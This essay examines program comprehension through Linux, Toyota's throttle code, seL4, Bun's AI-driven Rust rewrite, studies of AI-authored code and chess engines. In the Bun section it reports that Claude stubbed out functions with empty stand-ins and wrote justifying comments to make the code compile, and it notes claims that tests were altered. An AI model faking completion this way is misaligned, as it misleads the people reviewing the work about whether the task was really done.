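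The division works only because of the interfaces. A program that reads a file calls the same function, "read", whether the file is on a disk, a memory stick or another computer. A layer of the kernel finds out which file system holds the file and calls that system's own reading function. Someone who writes a new file system supplies a table of functions for opening, reading, writing and so on, and can ignore both the programs that will use it and the other file systems. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* describes an extreme example in version 7.3, a small file system called FailFS that deliberately fails every operation so that administrators can cut a program off from files. The same release completes a framework that lets developers write their own rules for which program runs next.

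A developer who has read the code of one file system and the interface around it can predict what it will do, change it on purpose and explain it to a colleague, which passes all three tests of understanding for that part of the kernel. That understanding holds as long as the neighbouring parts behave as their interfaces specify, but interfaces leave things out, especially timing. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Released With Faster I/O Performance* mentions a fix for rare startup failures, dating from 2024, on machines with several processors. Such faults usually depend on which processor reaches a certain point first, and a reader can go through each function involved without noticing anything wrong.

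### Toyota's throttle software

Most people can understand a mechanical control by looking at it. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin gives the example of the centrifugal governor in *Physicality and Comprehensibility* (2017). Its spinning weights swing outwards as an engine speeds up, which closes the throttle. Bellovin saw a picture of one as a child and understood at once how it worked. A program that does the same job has to read a speed sensor, average the last few readings, work out how fast to move a valve, and keep the engine from swinging above and below the right speed. People without training can't watch any of that happen.

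Toyota made a replacement of this kind in the 2002 Camry. Until then, a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that limits how much air reaches the engine. In the new system, sensors measure the pedal's position, a program calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor opens it. After some drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry.

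NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to the source code. In its software appendix, NASA counts about 296,000 lines of code, excluding comments, and slightly more lines of comments. The code was readable, though the comments were in Japanese. Toyota also had strict naming rules. For instance, a variable (a named place in memory) whose name begins with "u4g_" holds an unsigned four-byte number and is global, which means every part of the program can read and overwrite it.

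The trouble was the number of global variables. The program consists of tasks that take turns on one processor, and an urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one. Suppose a task reads a variable with the value 10, to add 1 to it, and an urgent task interrupts and sets the variable to 20. When the first task resumes, it writes 11, and the 20 is lost. Programmers can prevent this by blocking interruptions for a moment. But nobody can tell from a function alone whether it needs that protection, because that depends on which other tasks use the variable. NASA counted 11,528 shared variables whose values can change. It estimated, from a lower count of 9,273, that checking them by hand at five to ten minutes each could take 17 to 34 weeks. Toyota told NASA that it had done such a check, and NASA found no discrepancies in a small random sample.

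Dividing the program into files did little to help. The code that learns the pedal's resting position, for example, fills nine source files and refers to 1,255 global variables from outside them. To be sure what those nine files did, an engineer had to find out what other code changed each of those variables, which is work that Parnas's interfaces were meant to save.

The names were less helpful than the rules suggest. Toyota's programmers called the same flag in memory "bis_4msm", "bis_af_xinka" and "bis_explsout_rev" in different places, so an engineer who searched for one name would miss the others. They also gave the name "sts_flags" to four different objects, and "NOT_EXIST" meant 0 in some files and 255 in others. Welsh's exception for deliberately obscure programs does not cover this code, because Toyota's programmers were not trying to obscure it and had an 81-page book of coding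 rules.

NASA searched the code with tools that flag suspicious patterns, tested possible orders of events in simplified models, and simulated the main control functions. It found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration on its own, but added in its summary that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The US Secretary of Transportation, Ray LaHood, dropped that reservation when he announced, according to IEEE Spectrum, that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

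A second group then read the code for longer. Lawyers suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into devices. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) writes that he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012. The slides for his testimony in a 2013 Oklahoma trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe about 18 months of work with the code in a secure room.

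According to Barr, a single flipped bit could make the throttle stick. The operating system keeps a record of which of the 24 tasks should run, and if a hardware glitch or a bug flips a bit in that record, a task can stop for good. One task, which Barr calls Task X, calculates the throttle angle. If it stops, another task keeps driving the throttle motor to the last angle calculated, whatever the driver does with the pedal. The fail-safe modes do not help because Toyota put them in Task X too. The watchdog, a timer that should restart the computer when the software fails, does not detect that Task X has stopped. In a test shown in Barr's slides, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour went beyond 90 after the task stopped, and nothing intervened for 30 seconds.

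NASA's and Barr's findings contradict each other less than the headlines about them did. NASA looked for a defect that could cause the problem by itself, while Barr asked what would happen after something had corrupted the memory. According to Barr, they also worked from different facts.

| Point | What NASA was told or believed, according to Barr | What Barr reports |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies of critical variables | Toyota always kept them | None for the target throttle angle or the record of tasks |
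| Error correction in the main memory | Present | Absent |
| Memory for unfinished function calls, 4,096 bytes, in use at worst | 41% | 94%, not counting functions that call themselves |
| Source code of the chip that monitors the main processor | Not supplied | Reviewed |

NASA's report confirms that its engineers thought multiple copies protected the throttle variables. The other rows depend mainly on Barr, whom the plaintiffs paid. After going through part of the testimony, the safety researcher Ladkin wrote in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013) that he still had no clear idea what Barr's team had identified. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury found against the company, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages, so no higher court examined the evidence. Barr conceded that he couldn't identify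 the specific defect with certainty and claimed only that the stopped task was more likely than not the cause. He makes a good case that the software could fail in this way, but a much weaker one that it did so on the day of the crash.

Both teams could read every line of code NASA received, and they still needed months to answer one question about it. Barr's team eventually explained one part well enough to predict what a real car would do when the task stopped, but no one could do the same for the whole program. Each of the 24 tasks may be running or stopped, which gives 2^24, or 16,777,216, combinations, without counting when a task stops or what the driver does next.

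### The seL4 kernel and its proof

Some programmers have built a system small enough for one person to read. A microkernel contains only the code that must run with full control of the machine, such as the code that protects one program's memory from another, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In 2009 Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, completed a proof that the code of its microkernel, seL4, matches the kernel's specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which corresponds directly to machine instructions. At 200 lines an hour, someone could read the C code in about a week, compared with ten months for the Camry's software.

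The specification states what the kernel may do and leaves out much of how it does it. For example, it says that the scheduler picks some program that is ready to run, while the C code uses priorities and queues to pick a particular one. The researchers proved that

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

which means that the code can never do anything the specification rules out, on any input and in any order of events. This is the certainty that Dijkstra said testing could not give.

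The seL4 proof covers 7,500 of seL4's lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every line of code. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it. The group estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. At the same ratio, a proof for Linux would need more than 800 million lines. That estimate is probably too low, because Klein, Andronick and colleagues designed seL4 to make the proof manageable, as they explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

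The proof also assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel are all correct, as *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) states. The group has since removed some of these assumptions. It no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct, because it has shown that the machine code carries out what the C code means. It has also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what. The proof still assumes that the hardware is correct, so if a stray particle flipped a bit in seL4's memory, as Barr supposed for the Camry, the proof would not guarantee anything about what happened next.

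Verifying the kernel also improved people's understanding of it. NICTA, the institute where the group then worked, reported in slides from 2009 that the process had uncovered about 460 bugs, 160 of them in the C code. The other 300 were in the design and the specification, so the designers had made almost twice as many mistakes about what they intended the kernel to do as about the code. To complete the proof, they had to write down why each operation is safe, and many of the reasons they had in mind turned out to be wrong.

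Someone who only trusts Isabelle's result gains certainty without any of this. The specification also doesn't compress the kernel very much, since it is about 4,900 lines long. Computer proofs in mathematics raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

### What programmers know and do not write down

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers build a theory of how their program deals with some part of the world, and that the program's text and documentation record only some of that theory. A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to that part of the world, justify each part of the program, and see how best to change it when someone wants something new. These abilities are close to the tests of understanding drawn from the planetary case.

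Naur's main evidence was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a larger language. The second group received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group. In several important cases it still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have ruined its structure. The first group saw the problem immediately each time and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Some years later other programmers took over without the first group's help, and Naur reports that their additions had made the original structure useless, though still visible. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can revive the theory from documents alone. He recommended that a new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

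The conclusion is broader than one anecdote can support. Barr's team worked out how Task X could fail and what would follow, without help from the people who wrote the code. But they learned little about why Toyota's engineers had put the fail-safes in the same task, and Naur cared most about such reasons. Linux developers preserve some of these reasons by writing an explanation for each change. That is more than most projects do, but when Darrick Wong stepped down in October 2026 after 23 years of work on the kernel, he must have left with a good deal of knowledge that nobody had asked him to write down.

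When developers don't know how a program works, they have to spend working time finding out. For *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xin Xia and colleagues installed recording software on the computers of 78 professional developers working on seven projects at two Chinese companies, and logged 3,148 hours of their activity in programming tools, web browsers and documents. Developers spent about 58 per cent of the time on comprehension, 24 per cent on finding their way around and only 5 per cent on editing code. Senior developers spent a smaller share on comprehension. The software could record that someone was scrolling through a file but not what they were thinking, so the 58 per cent depends on how the researchers classified the activity. Even if the true share were half that, the developers would still have spent several times as long understanding code as editing it.

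Not knowing why code was written a certain way seems to cause developers more trouble than the code itself. Thomas LaToza, Gina Venolia and Robert DeLine surveyed developers at Microsoft for *Maintaining Mental Models* (2006), and about two thirds said that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem. Developers looked for the rationale in the code first, and if that failed they asked a colleague, which works only as long as the colleague stays.

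Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned of large systems that many programmers had patched together over years and that nobody understood any longer. He expected that people would accept decisions they could not dispute, because they had no way to find out the rules behind them. He also expected that programmers would be able to add to these systems but not change them substantially, because doing so might break them beyond repair.

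Linux has grown for 35 years, and its developers can still change it. In version 7.3 they removed an old method of tracking free disk space from one file system and reworked how the kernel divides processor time among groups of programs. The Camry's software comes closer to what Weizenbaum feared. According to Barr's slides, a Toyota employee testified that the company did not receive the source code for the chip that monitors the main processor. So Toyota's engineers could not have read the code for the last electronic safeguard in cars the company sold. Langdon's remark that the world profits from such systems would not have explained to a driver why the car had sped up.

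### Tracing a fault on demand

Welsh claimed that people can inspect source code and understand it. This is false for Linux as a whole and very nearly false for the Camry's software as a whole, but it is much closer to true for parts of a system. The best evidence for this is the way developers trace faults.

Suppose a laptop's sound worked in the previous version of Linux and fails in version 7.3. The developers' records list all 18,765 changes between the two, in order. A developer builds the kernel as it stood halfway through the list and tests the sound. If the sound works, the harmful change is in the second half of the list. Otherwise it is in the first. Each test halves the number of changes left to search, so 15 tests are enough to find the harmful one, since 2^15 is 32,768. The developer can then see which lines changed, who changed them and what reason they gave. Someone who has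 never read the rest of the kernel can do this in a day or two.

Nobody can search the history of a neural network's weights in the same way. A researcher could save the network after every training step and find the step at which a behaviour appeared, but gradient descent adjusts nearly all the weights at each step, and no person had a reason for any particular adjustment.

The method works only if the fault appears when someone tests for it, a weakness that the Toyota case also exposed. If a computer fails to start once in 100 attempts, a developer needs about 300 successful starts in a row to be 95 per cent sure that a version is free of the fault, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Fifteen such tests could take 4,500 starts. This may partly explain why some start-up failures from 2024 were still in the kernel in 2026. NASA never had a car that reproduced the reported acceleration. The engine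 computer could restart in about a tenth of a second, too fast for the driver to notice, and it kept no record of restarts. Engineers could work out from the code what the program would do in any given state, but they had no way to find out which state it had been in.

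## Half a million lines of code written by AI

Linux, the Camry's software and seL4 all had human authors, so somebody once knew why each part was there. That is no longer true of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he had AI translate the program into another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an Anthropic model that was not yet on sale, so he had reasons to present the project favourably, but he also describes its mistakes in detail.

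He wanted to get rid of a family of memory bugs. A program has to give back each piece of memory exactly once, when it has finished using it. If it never gives memory back, it uses more and more. If it gives the same piece back twice, or keeps using a piece it has given back, it may crash. Zig programmers have to write the instruction to give memory back wherever it is needed. The Rust compiler adds most of these instructions itself and rejects many programs that would misuse memory.

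### What Sumner specified

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to express the patterns in Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the guide is 600 lines long and quotes some of its rules. One forbids Rust's standard functions for files and networks, because Bun has its own way of interacting with the operating system. Another allows Claude to rearrange a few steps if the code wouldn't otherwise compile, as long as it leaves a note for people comparing the two versions.

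A second document listed how long the memory behind each field of Bun's data structures has to last. Rust programmers often have to state this in the code, while Bun's Zig programmers had partly relied on keeping track of it themselves. Claude worked out the answers from the code, other copies of Claude checked them, and Sumner read over both documents.

He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows did the work, up to four at a time, with 16 copies of Claude in each. Typically one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code without the author's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they caught a bug in code that the Rust compiler had accepted. The code scheduled a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately,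 so the library would have used memory that had already been freed.

The system produced about 1,300 lines a minute at its fastest. A person reading at the textbook pace of 200 lines an hour would need six and a half hours to get through one minute of that output.

None of it worked at first. Sumner had divided Bun into about 100 parts that compile separately, and after he dealt with the circular dependencies between them, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When he asked Claude to get the parts to compile, it began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, rather than repairing the code by hand, and says the problem stopped within a few hours.

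### What the tests covered and what Sumner read

Bun's tests are programs that run on Bun, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On one Linux system they make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner adopted the new code on 14 May, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. He reports that he didn't skip or delete any tests.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaint that the developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims could be true, since a test can be altered without being deleted, and some alterations may be harmless. Sumner mentions a test that expects an error when a file has 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed it because it needed less memory and read the file successfully. Finding out whether the other alterations are also harmless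 would require looking at each altered test.

Sumner says he checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies and read "a lot of the code" himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. The change added 1,009,272 lines, so he can't have read most of them before adopting it. He would have covered about 5 per cent if he had read 200 lines an hour, day and night, for 11 days. Comparing a translation with its original is probably faster, but even at five times that pace he would have covered about a quarter.

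### The faults that got through

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust version, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

For example, Bun's development server keeps a list of files to reload when a programmer edits them. One line of Zig added a file to the list and checked the result, using a function called "assert". The Rust line looked almost identical but used "debug_assert!". When Rust compiles a program for release, it removes everything inside a debug_assert!, which here included the instruction to add the file. The server therefore worked in the developers' test builds but failed in the version for users. To notice the bug, someone comparing the two lines would need to know this detail of Rust and think of it while reading them.

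A careful reader could have caught a different fault without any such knowledge. Claude had set the size of a block of memory to 64, where the Zig version used 2,048, and had left a comment calling the number a placeholder until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. This cut the maximum number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. They also triggered an old bug that Claude had copied from the Zig code, where it could not occur because the limit was higher.

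The port also seems to have done much of what Sumner wanted. He counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes. When he had each version package the same project 2,000 times, the old one was using 6,745 megabytes of memory by the end and the new one 609. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the old version's database connections stopped working after a paused machine resumed, and it moved to the Rust version. The new code was in use before its official release. Willison found the version number 1.4.0 inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when the newest public version of Bun was still 1.3.14.

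Bun's release notes for version 1.4 claim more than 2,900 fixed issues, and Sumner's notes for the next release, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), add 202. The first total counts fixes since version 1.3.0, which was still written in Zig, so neither number measures how many mistakes the AI introduced.

### Who understands the new code

A very short description of the Rust code is that each file does what the corresponding Zig file did. Like the rule for the alternating string, this description has exceptions, and the 19 regressions are the ones people have found so far. It helps only people who already understand the Zig version, and Sumner claims only that anyone who understands the old code understands the translation.

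Much of what Naur called a program's theory probably survived at Bun, because Sumner designed the original and still runs the project. The list of memory lifetimes also records some things that the team had kept in their heads, although Claude inferred them from the code and could not tell which of the old choices had been deliberate. The case is weaker for the division into 100 parts, because Claude decided where much of the entangled code should go, and there may be no person who knows why.

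The old code wasn't especially clear either. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that his team regularly reads programs written in the language and grew increasingly horrified by Bun's code. He isn't neutral, since Bun has just abandoned his language, but a faithful translation preserves a program's faults along with its design.

People hadn't written all of the old code either. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes Buz, which continues the Zig version. Its founder opposes the use of AI but plans to clean up the inherited code with AI tools, because he thinks nobody could sort out some 600,000 lines of "AI slop" by hand. He won't accept contributions from people until the code is fit for them to work on. "Slop" is unfair to the parts Sumner wrote before such tools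 existed. Still, the founder has access to all of the code and considers reading it unrealistic.

Welsh's claim that people can inspect source code holds up fairly well here. Once users reported the regressions, developers traced them to particular lines, and Sumner could explain several of them in a paragraph each, even though no person had written those lines. The Linux method of testing a version from the middle of the history would have been less useful, because no version ran for the first days of the port. Developers could instead run the last Zig version next to the Rust one and look for where they diverged. They have no original to compare with when AI writes a new program from scratch.

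### More code and less review

Companies use AI mostly to add features and fix bugs, not to translate finished programs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows an unnamed software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

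The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because developers started using AI in different months, He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over that time. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 and that company-wide trends account for the rest. They are more certain of the effect's direction than of its size. By the end of this period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

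| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed pull requests, because the total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. Of every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in the earlier period, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

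Even so, the quality measures hardly moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the program fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that counting reverts misses defects nobody has noticed, and that the same number of reverts makes up a smaller share when the number of pull requests grows quickly.

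Flat revert rates are very little evidence of whether developers understand the code. A developer can undo a change that broke something without knowing why it broke. If tests and AI reviewers catch the same faults at two companies, their revert rates will be the same even if everybody at one company can explain the code and nobody at the other can. The lack of understanding should show when someone has to adapt old code to a purpose its author did not foresee, or when a fault involves several changes that nobody has looked at together. The steepest rise in AI-authored code came after November 2025, and the data stop in April 2026, which is too early to see much of either.

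Volunteer projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people made with AI and found that 79.0 per cent of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors with little stake in a project had their AI-assisted changes merged with less scrutiny than its core members did, so core developers approving their own work can't be the whole explanation.

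*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show who decided what the code should do. AI wrote almost all of the Rust translation of Bun, for example, but people designed most of what it does.

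Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the result. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who says that on some days they have no idea what they have been doing. Two remarks can't show how common this is, but both speakers are experts who could read the code if they chose to.

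### Experiments on programmers and their AI's code

Programmers who supervise AI may learn less about a program than they would by writing it themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. The experimenter then planted errors in both, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participant to find them. On average, participants worked 20 per cent faster on code they had written alone and found 11 per cent more of the errors. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The tasks were single functions and the chatbot was a fairly small model, so the results may not apply to large programs or newer tools.

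*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent produced better games in less time but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well.

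Half of those questions asked what elements the code contained, which is closer to a test of memory. The agent's users also did worse on the three questions that asked what a piece of code was for. The gap did not persist on the last three, which asked what would happen if a piece of code changed. That weakens the result, because predicting the effect of a change is a better sign of understanding than remembering the names of functions.

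The students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the students who had used the agent did worse. Earlier experiments that Oertel and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library, and those who used AI scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Two smaller experiments found no clear difference in comprehension. In several of these studies, how people used the tool seems to matter a good deal. Balepur and colleagues link low scores to pasting in the task description and accepting edits automatically. In another experiment, developers who kept checking the AI's work understood the code better.

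Bodkin and colleagues propose examining staff at AI companies much as universities examine doctoral candidates. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they could. No one person would need to know everything, as long as somebody in the group understood each important part. The auditors also would not expect the group to explain why a trained model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the industry can.

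## Chess programs and what people have learned from them

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Chess players have lived with stronger machines ever since, and they have good reason to find out how those machines win. How much they can learn from a program depends on the form its skill takes. IBM's engineers wrote most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand. An endgame tablebase lists perfect moves without explanations. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to judge positions by playing against itself.

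### Search and evaluation in Deep Blue

Deep Blue searches, which means it tries out moves, replies and replies to those replies. Wherever it stops, it gives the position a score, its evaluation. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluations are +3 and −1 after A, and +1 and +0.5 after B, with positive numbers favouring White. Black will choose the lower number each time, so A is worth −1, B is worth +0.5, and White should play B:

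value = max over White's moves of (min over Black's replies of the evaluation)

The program can skip some of this work. If it has already examined B and then finds the reply that makes A worth −1, it can ignore the other reply to A, because A is already worse than B.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the engineers' machine used 480 chess chips to examine an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of its 1997 match. In three minutes it looked about 12 half-moves ahead along every line (a half-move is one move by one player), and further where the players had little choice. Whenever a player had only one good move, the program could add credit to that line, and it extended the line once the credit reached a threshold. In tests on a smaller version, the engineers estimated that some lines went about 40 half-moves deep.

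The evaluation is essentially a weighted sum:

E = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f stands for a pattern on the board and each w for its value. The chips recognise about 8,000 patterns. For rooks, the program looks up a value in a table for each column of the board. The value depends on five facts: whether an enemy pawn stands in the column (2 possibilities), what obstructs or protects the far end (4), whether the player has a pawn there (2), how many of the player's rooks have a clear view (3) and how central the column is (4). The table therefore has 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for each side.

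### Whether the builders knew what every number meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, contrast Deep Blue with neural networks. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program and every number it generated meant, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour.

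The rook table supports the claim about meaning, because nearly every number in it stands for something in chess. Each entry has ten bits. Six give the value of the formation, and the other four give the amount to add when the column is near the enemy king. A few entries describe impossible situations, such as a pawn on its own side's back row, but the engineers knew which ones.

The part about predicting behaviour fits the engineers' account less well. They set most of the weights by hand and found this hard because there were so many. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, they used an automatic tool to look for patterns whose exact weights hardly mattered. It adjusted selected weights step by step and picked out those that never settled on a value. The patterns it found included rooks on columns, king safety and piece mobility, which the engineers then redesigned. They had known what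 these patterns meant, but not how little the program's play depended on the weights they had chosen.

A second tool adjusted the weights for the pawns that shelter a king. It showed that the engineers had set these weights systematically too low, and the engineers raised them before the rematch. Campbell and colleagues report some evidence that the program played better as a result.

Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, relied more on automatic tuning. In 1988 its team fitted about 100 parameters to 868 grandmaster games, assuming that the winner's move was better than the alternatives. When they let the program tune whole tables, it produced odd-looking curves in which one team member recognised familiar chess advice that nobody had put there. For example, the bonus for advancing a pawn became larger near the centre of the board. The team also found that the program didn't reliably play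 better when it chose more of the grandmasters' moves.

In both machines, tuning changed the value of a weight but not what it referred to. A weight for the king's pawn shelter still applies to pawn shelter after a program has raised it. So Yudkowsky and Soares are largely right about what the numbers mean, but they overstate how well anyone could predict the effect of changing one.

The numbers Deep Blue generated as it ran are harder to explain. A move's score is clearly defined as the evaluation at the end of the best line the program found, but perhaps no one can explain why it came to +0.5 and not +0.3. At its average speed, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, and a person looking at one position a second would need about 720 years to go through them. A player can follow the main line and ask about an alternative, which is often enough. However, the search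 didn't always run the same way twice, because timing affected how the machine divided the work among its processors, and the engineers say this made faults much harder to find.

Deep Blue's engineers could still improve the program on purpose. For the 1997 rematch, they increased the number of patterns from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, partly to correct mistakes it had made against Kasparov and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. One rule applies when a rook is behind a pawn of its own side, which normally blocks it. If the pawn may be able to capture an enemy pawn, the column may soon open, so the program gives the rook about half the value it would get for an open column. According to the engineers, this rule was critically important in the second game.

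A coach could teach a pupil that rule in a minute, but the pupil still wouldn't play like Deep Blue, because no person can search 126 million positions a second. The evaluation was the part of Deep Blue that people could read, but it taught them little because they had written most of it.

### Building perfect play backwards from checkmate

A tablebase covers endgames, in which only a few pieces remain, and records the result of perfect play for every possible arrangement of those pieces. Its makers start from checkmate and work backwards. In chess notation, the letters a to h name the columns of the board and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows. Black is in checkmate when White's king is on b6, White's rook is on c8 and Black's king is on a8. The rook attacks Black's king, which can't escape because the rook also attacks b8 and White's king attacks a7 and b7. The program labels this checkmate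 position 0.

Now the program takes back White's last move. If the rook is on c1 and it is White's turn, White can mate by moving the rook to c8, so the label is 1. Next the program takes back a move by Black. Suppose it is Black's turn, with Black's king on b8 and the rook on c1, and White's pieces cover every square the king could go to except a8. Black's only legal move leads to a position labeled 1, so this position is also labeled 1. If Black could also move to an unlabeled position, the program would have to leave this one blank for now. The program then takes back another White move, so that the rook is on c2, Black's king is on b8 and it is White's turn. White can't mate at once but can move the rook to c1, so the label is 2.

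If d(p) is the number of moves White needs from position p, the whole procedure comes down to two rules:

White to move: d(p) = 1 + the smallest d among the positions White can reach

Black to move: d(p) = the largest d among the positions Black can reach, once all of them have labels

The program repeats these steps until it can't add more labels. White can't force a win from any position still unlabeled. Captures and promotions lead to other endgames, so the program looks those up in tables it has already built. Each label follows from earlier ones, and anyone who understands the two rules can see why the table must be right, provided the program has no bugs.

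Computers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The longest forced mate takes 549 moves, more than ten times the length of an ordinary game. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a shorter computer win of 262 moves and thought a grandmaster would understand its moves no better than a beginner.

A person with the tablebase can look up the result of any position in its endgame, so asking for predictions doesn't reveal whether they understand the endgame. The tablebase has no gaps within that endgame, whereas Brahe's catalogue lacked the nights he had not observed. But if the rules changed so that stalemate, now a draw, became a loss for the player with no legal move, someone who understood the endgame could work out some of the consequences. Someone who had only the tablebase would have to build a new one.

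### Experts who tried to learn from the tables

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a table for king and queen against king and rook to a conference in Toronto. It had about four million entries. The side with the queen wins from almost every starting position, and chess masters believed they could always win those positions. *The Creative Computer* (1984), by Donald Michie and Rory Johnston, describes how two masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to beat the table. They failed repeatedly, even though they could have won from every position they faced.

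Players learn to keep the rook close to its king, so that the king can protect it. Thompson's program kept separating the two, because it always chose the move that delayed defeat longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind its defence, but Thompson could only say of any move that it was in the table.

Despite their failure, a person can learn from a table. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed at his first attempt against Thompson's program. He then studied the endgame, and at his second attempt he captured the rook on the 50th move, the last the rules allowed. He had learned from the program's defence which parts of the usual method didn't work. He still needed many more moves than perfect play requires.

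Experts found two bishops against a knight much harder. The Spectator's *Brace of bishops*, a 1991 chess column, says that chess theorists considered this endgame a draw in 1975. The columnist had to play it that year without knowing the right strategy. He tried to crowd Black's king and knight into a corner and won the knight in 25 moves. In 1983 a table by Thompson showed that the bishops generally win, though the win can take 66 moves. Players had relied on a defensive position near a corner that two nineteenth-century authors, Kling and Horwitz, had thought safe. The bishops can break it up, but Black often sets up the same defence in another corner, and White has to break it up again.

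In the 1980s, John Roycroft, an authority on endgame compositions, tried to master this endgame with the help of the database. Unlike Berliner and Day, he had time to study and a source that could correct any move, but he still did not master it. His failure shows that even an expert may need more than a complete set of correct answers, though it doesn't prove that no teachable method exists.

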